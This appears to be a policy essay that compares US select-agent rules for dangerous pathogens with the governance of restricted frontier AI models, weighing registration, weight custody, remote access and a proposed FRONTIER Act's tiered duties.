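The United States already has a detailed system for deciding who may hold organisms and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run this system, the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress strengthened in 2002 after the anthrax letters.

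A university that wants to study the anthrax bacterium registers with the CDC for that organism and for the rooms where staff will work with it, and appoints an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The law excludes certain people, including those with serious criminal convictions and most nationals of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Nationals of other countries, such as Canada, are not excluded because of their nationality.

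The CDC must still approve the transfer before the university can get a sample, and the university must confirm that the sample has arrived. Inspectors may visit without warning, and the university must report a theft, loss or release immediately. If the CDC refuses or cancels the university's registration, the university has 30 days to appeal in writing. A researcher who loses her own approval has 180 days to appeal.

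| | Dangerous pathogens | Restricted models today |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Organisms and toxins on a public list | Under the June order, models above a classified threshold |
| Institutions | Register for up to three years | No public register of who holds weights |
| Individuals | Need government approval after an FBI check | Developer's own rules; a clearance on classified networks |
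| Transfers | Need approval in advance | Mostly a matter of contract inside the United States |
| Inspection | Government inspectors, without warning if they wish | Evaluators whom the developer admits |
| Refusal | Written appeal, then court | Usually a new application to the developer |

The comparison works best for custody of weights. Few developers and hosts hold them, just as few laboratories hold anthrax, and a statute could require each one to register, vet its staff, record every copy and admit inspectors. It could also require an agency that received weights under the June order to prove that it had deleted them.

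Rules like those for anthrax work badly for remote access to a model. People must have anthrax to use it, but thousands can prompt Mythos over the internet in an afternoon without holding a copy. FBI checks for all of them would be slow, and the developer already has a better control because it can monitor their use and cut them off. A laboratory also can't make anthrax safe for the public by adding a filter, but Anthropic does something similar with the underlying model when it sells Fable. A law covering every use of that model would therefore put office workers using Fable under the same rules as bioweapons researchers.

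Theft of model weights is also harder to detect than theft of a pathogen. A missing vial leaves a gap in the inventory, although a thief can avoid this by taking a tiny sample and growing more. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would need to examine network records and access logs to find evidence of a copy. Finally, the pathogen list changes slowly, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months. A list of named models would quickly go out of date, so a statute would have to define what it covers by capability.

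### Would a statute be slow, or favour large developers?

Mark and Scher consider rulemaking one of the largest obstacles to approving models by regulation, because agencies usually take longer to write rules than developers take to release something new. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to write the main rules, with public comment, and would give developers at least a year to publish their safety plans. A model restricted when Congress passes the Act could be obsolete before anyone audits its developer.

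The objection is weaker in an emergency. A provisional order could take effect almost as quickly as Lutnick's letter did, and the developer would get a hearing afterwards. But officials would have trouble responding to a danger that the drafters did not foresee. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the Act to cover an equally capable model trained with less computing power.

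Large developers can also afford compliance more easily. The FRONTIER Act tries to offset this by tying its duties to size. The annual audit applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The requirement for a licensed verification organisation applies to those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, and an emergency order could still stop the model's release.

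These tiers answer much of the complaint about cost, but a small company with a dangerous model would get less scrutiny than a large one with a similar model. The verification organisations might also become too close to the few companies that need them. The Act would require yearly reports to Congress on the organisations' independence, but these would be more likely to reveal such a problem than to prevent it.

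Some of the demand for a statute comes from developers. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June directive, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic is one of the companies best able to comply with such a law, so its support deserves some suspicion. But a smaller developer that has never seen the framework could at least read a statute and sue the Secretary under it.
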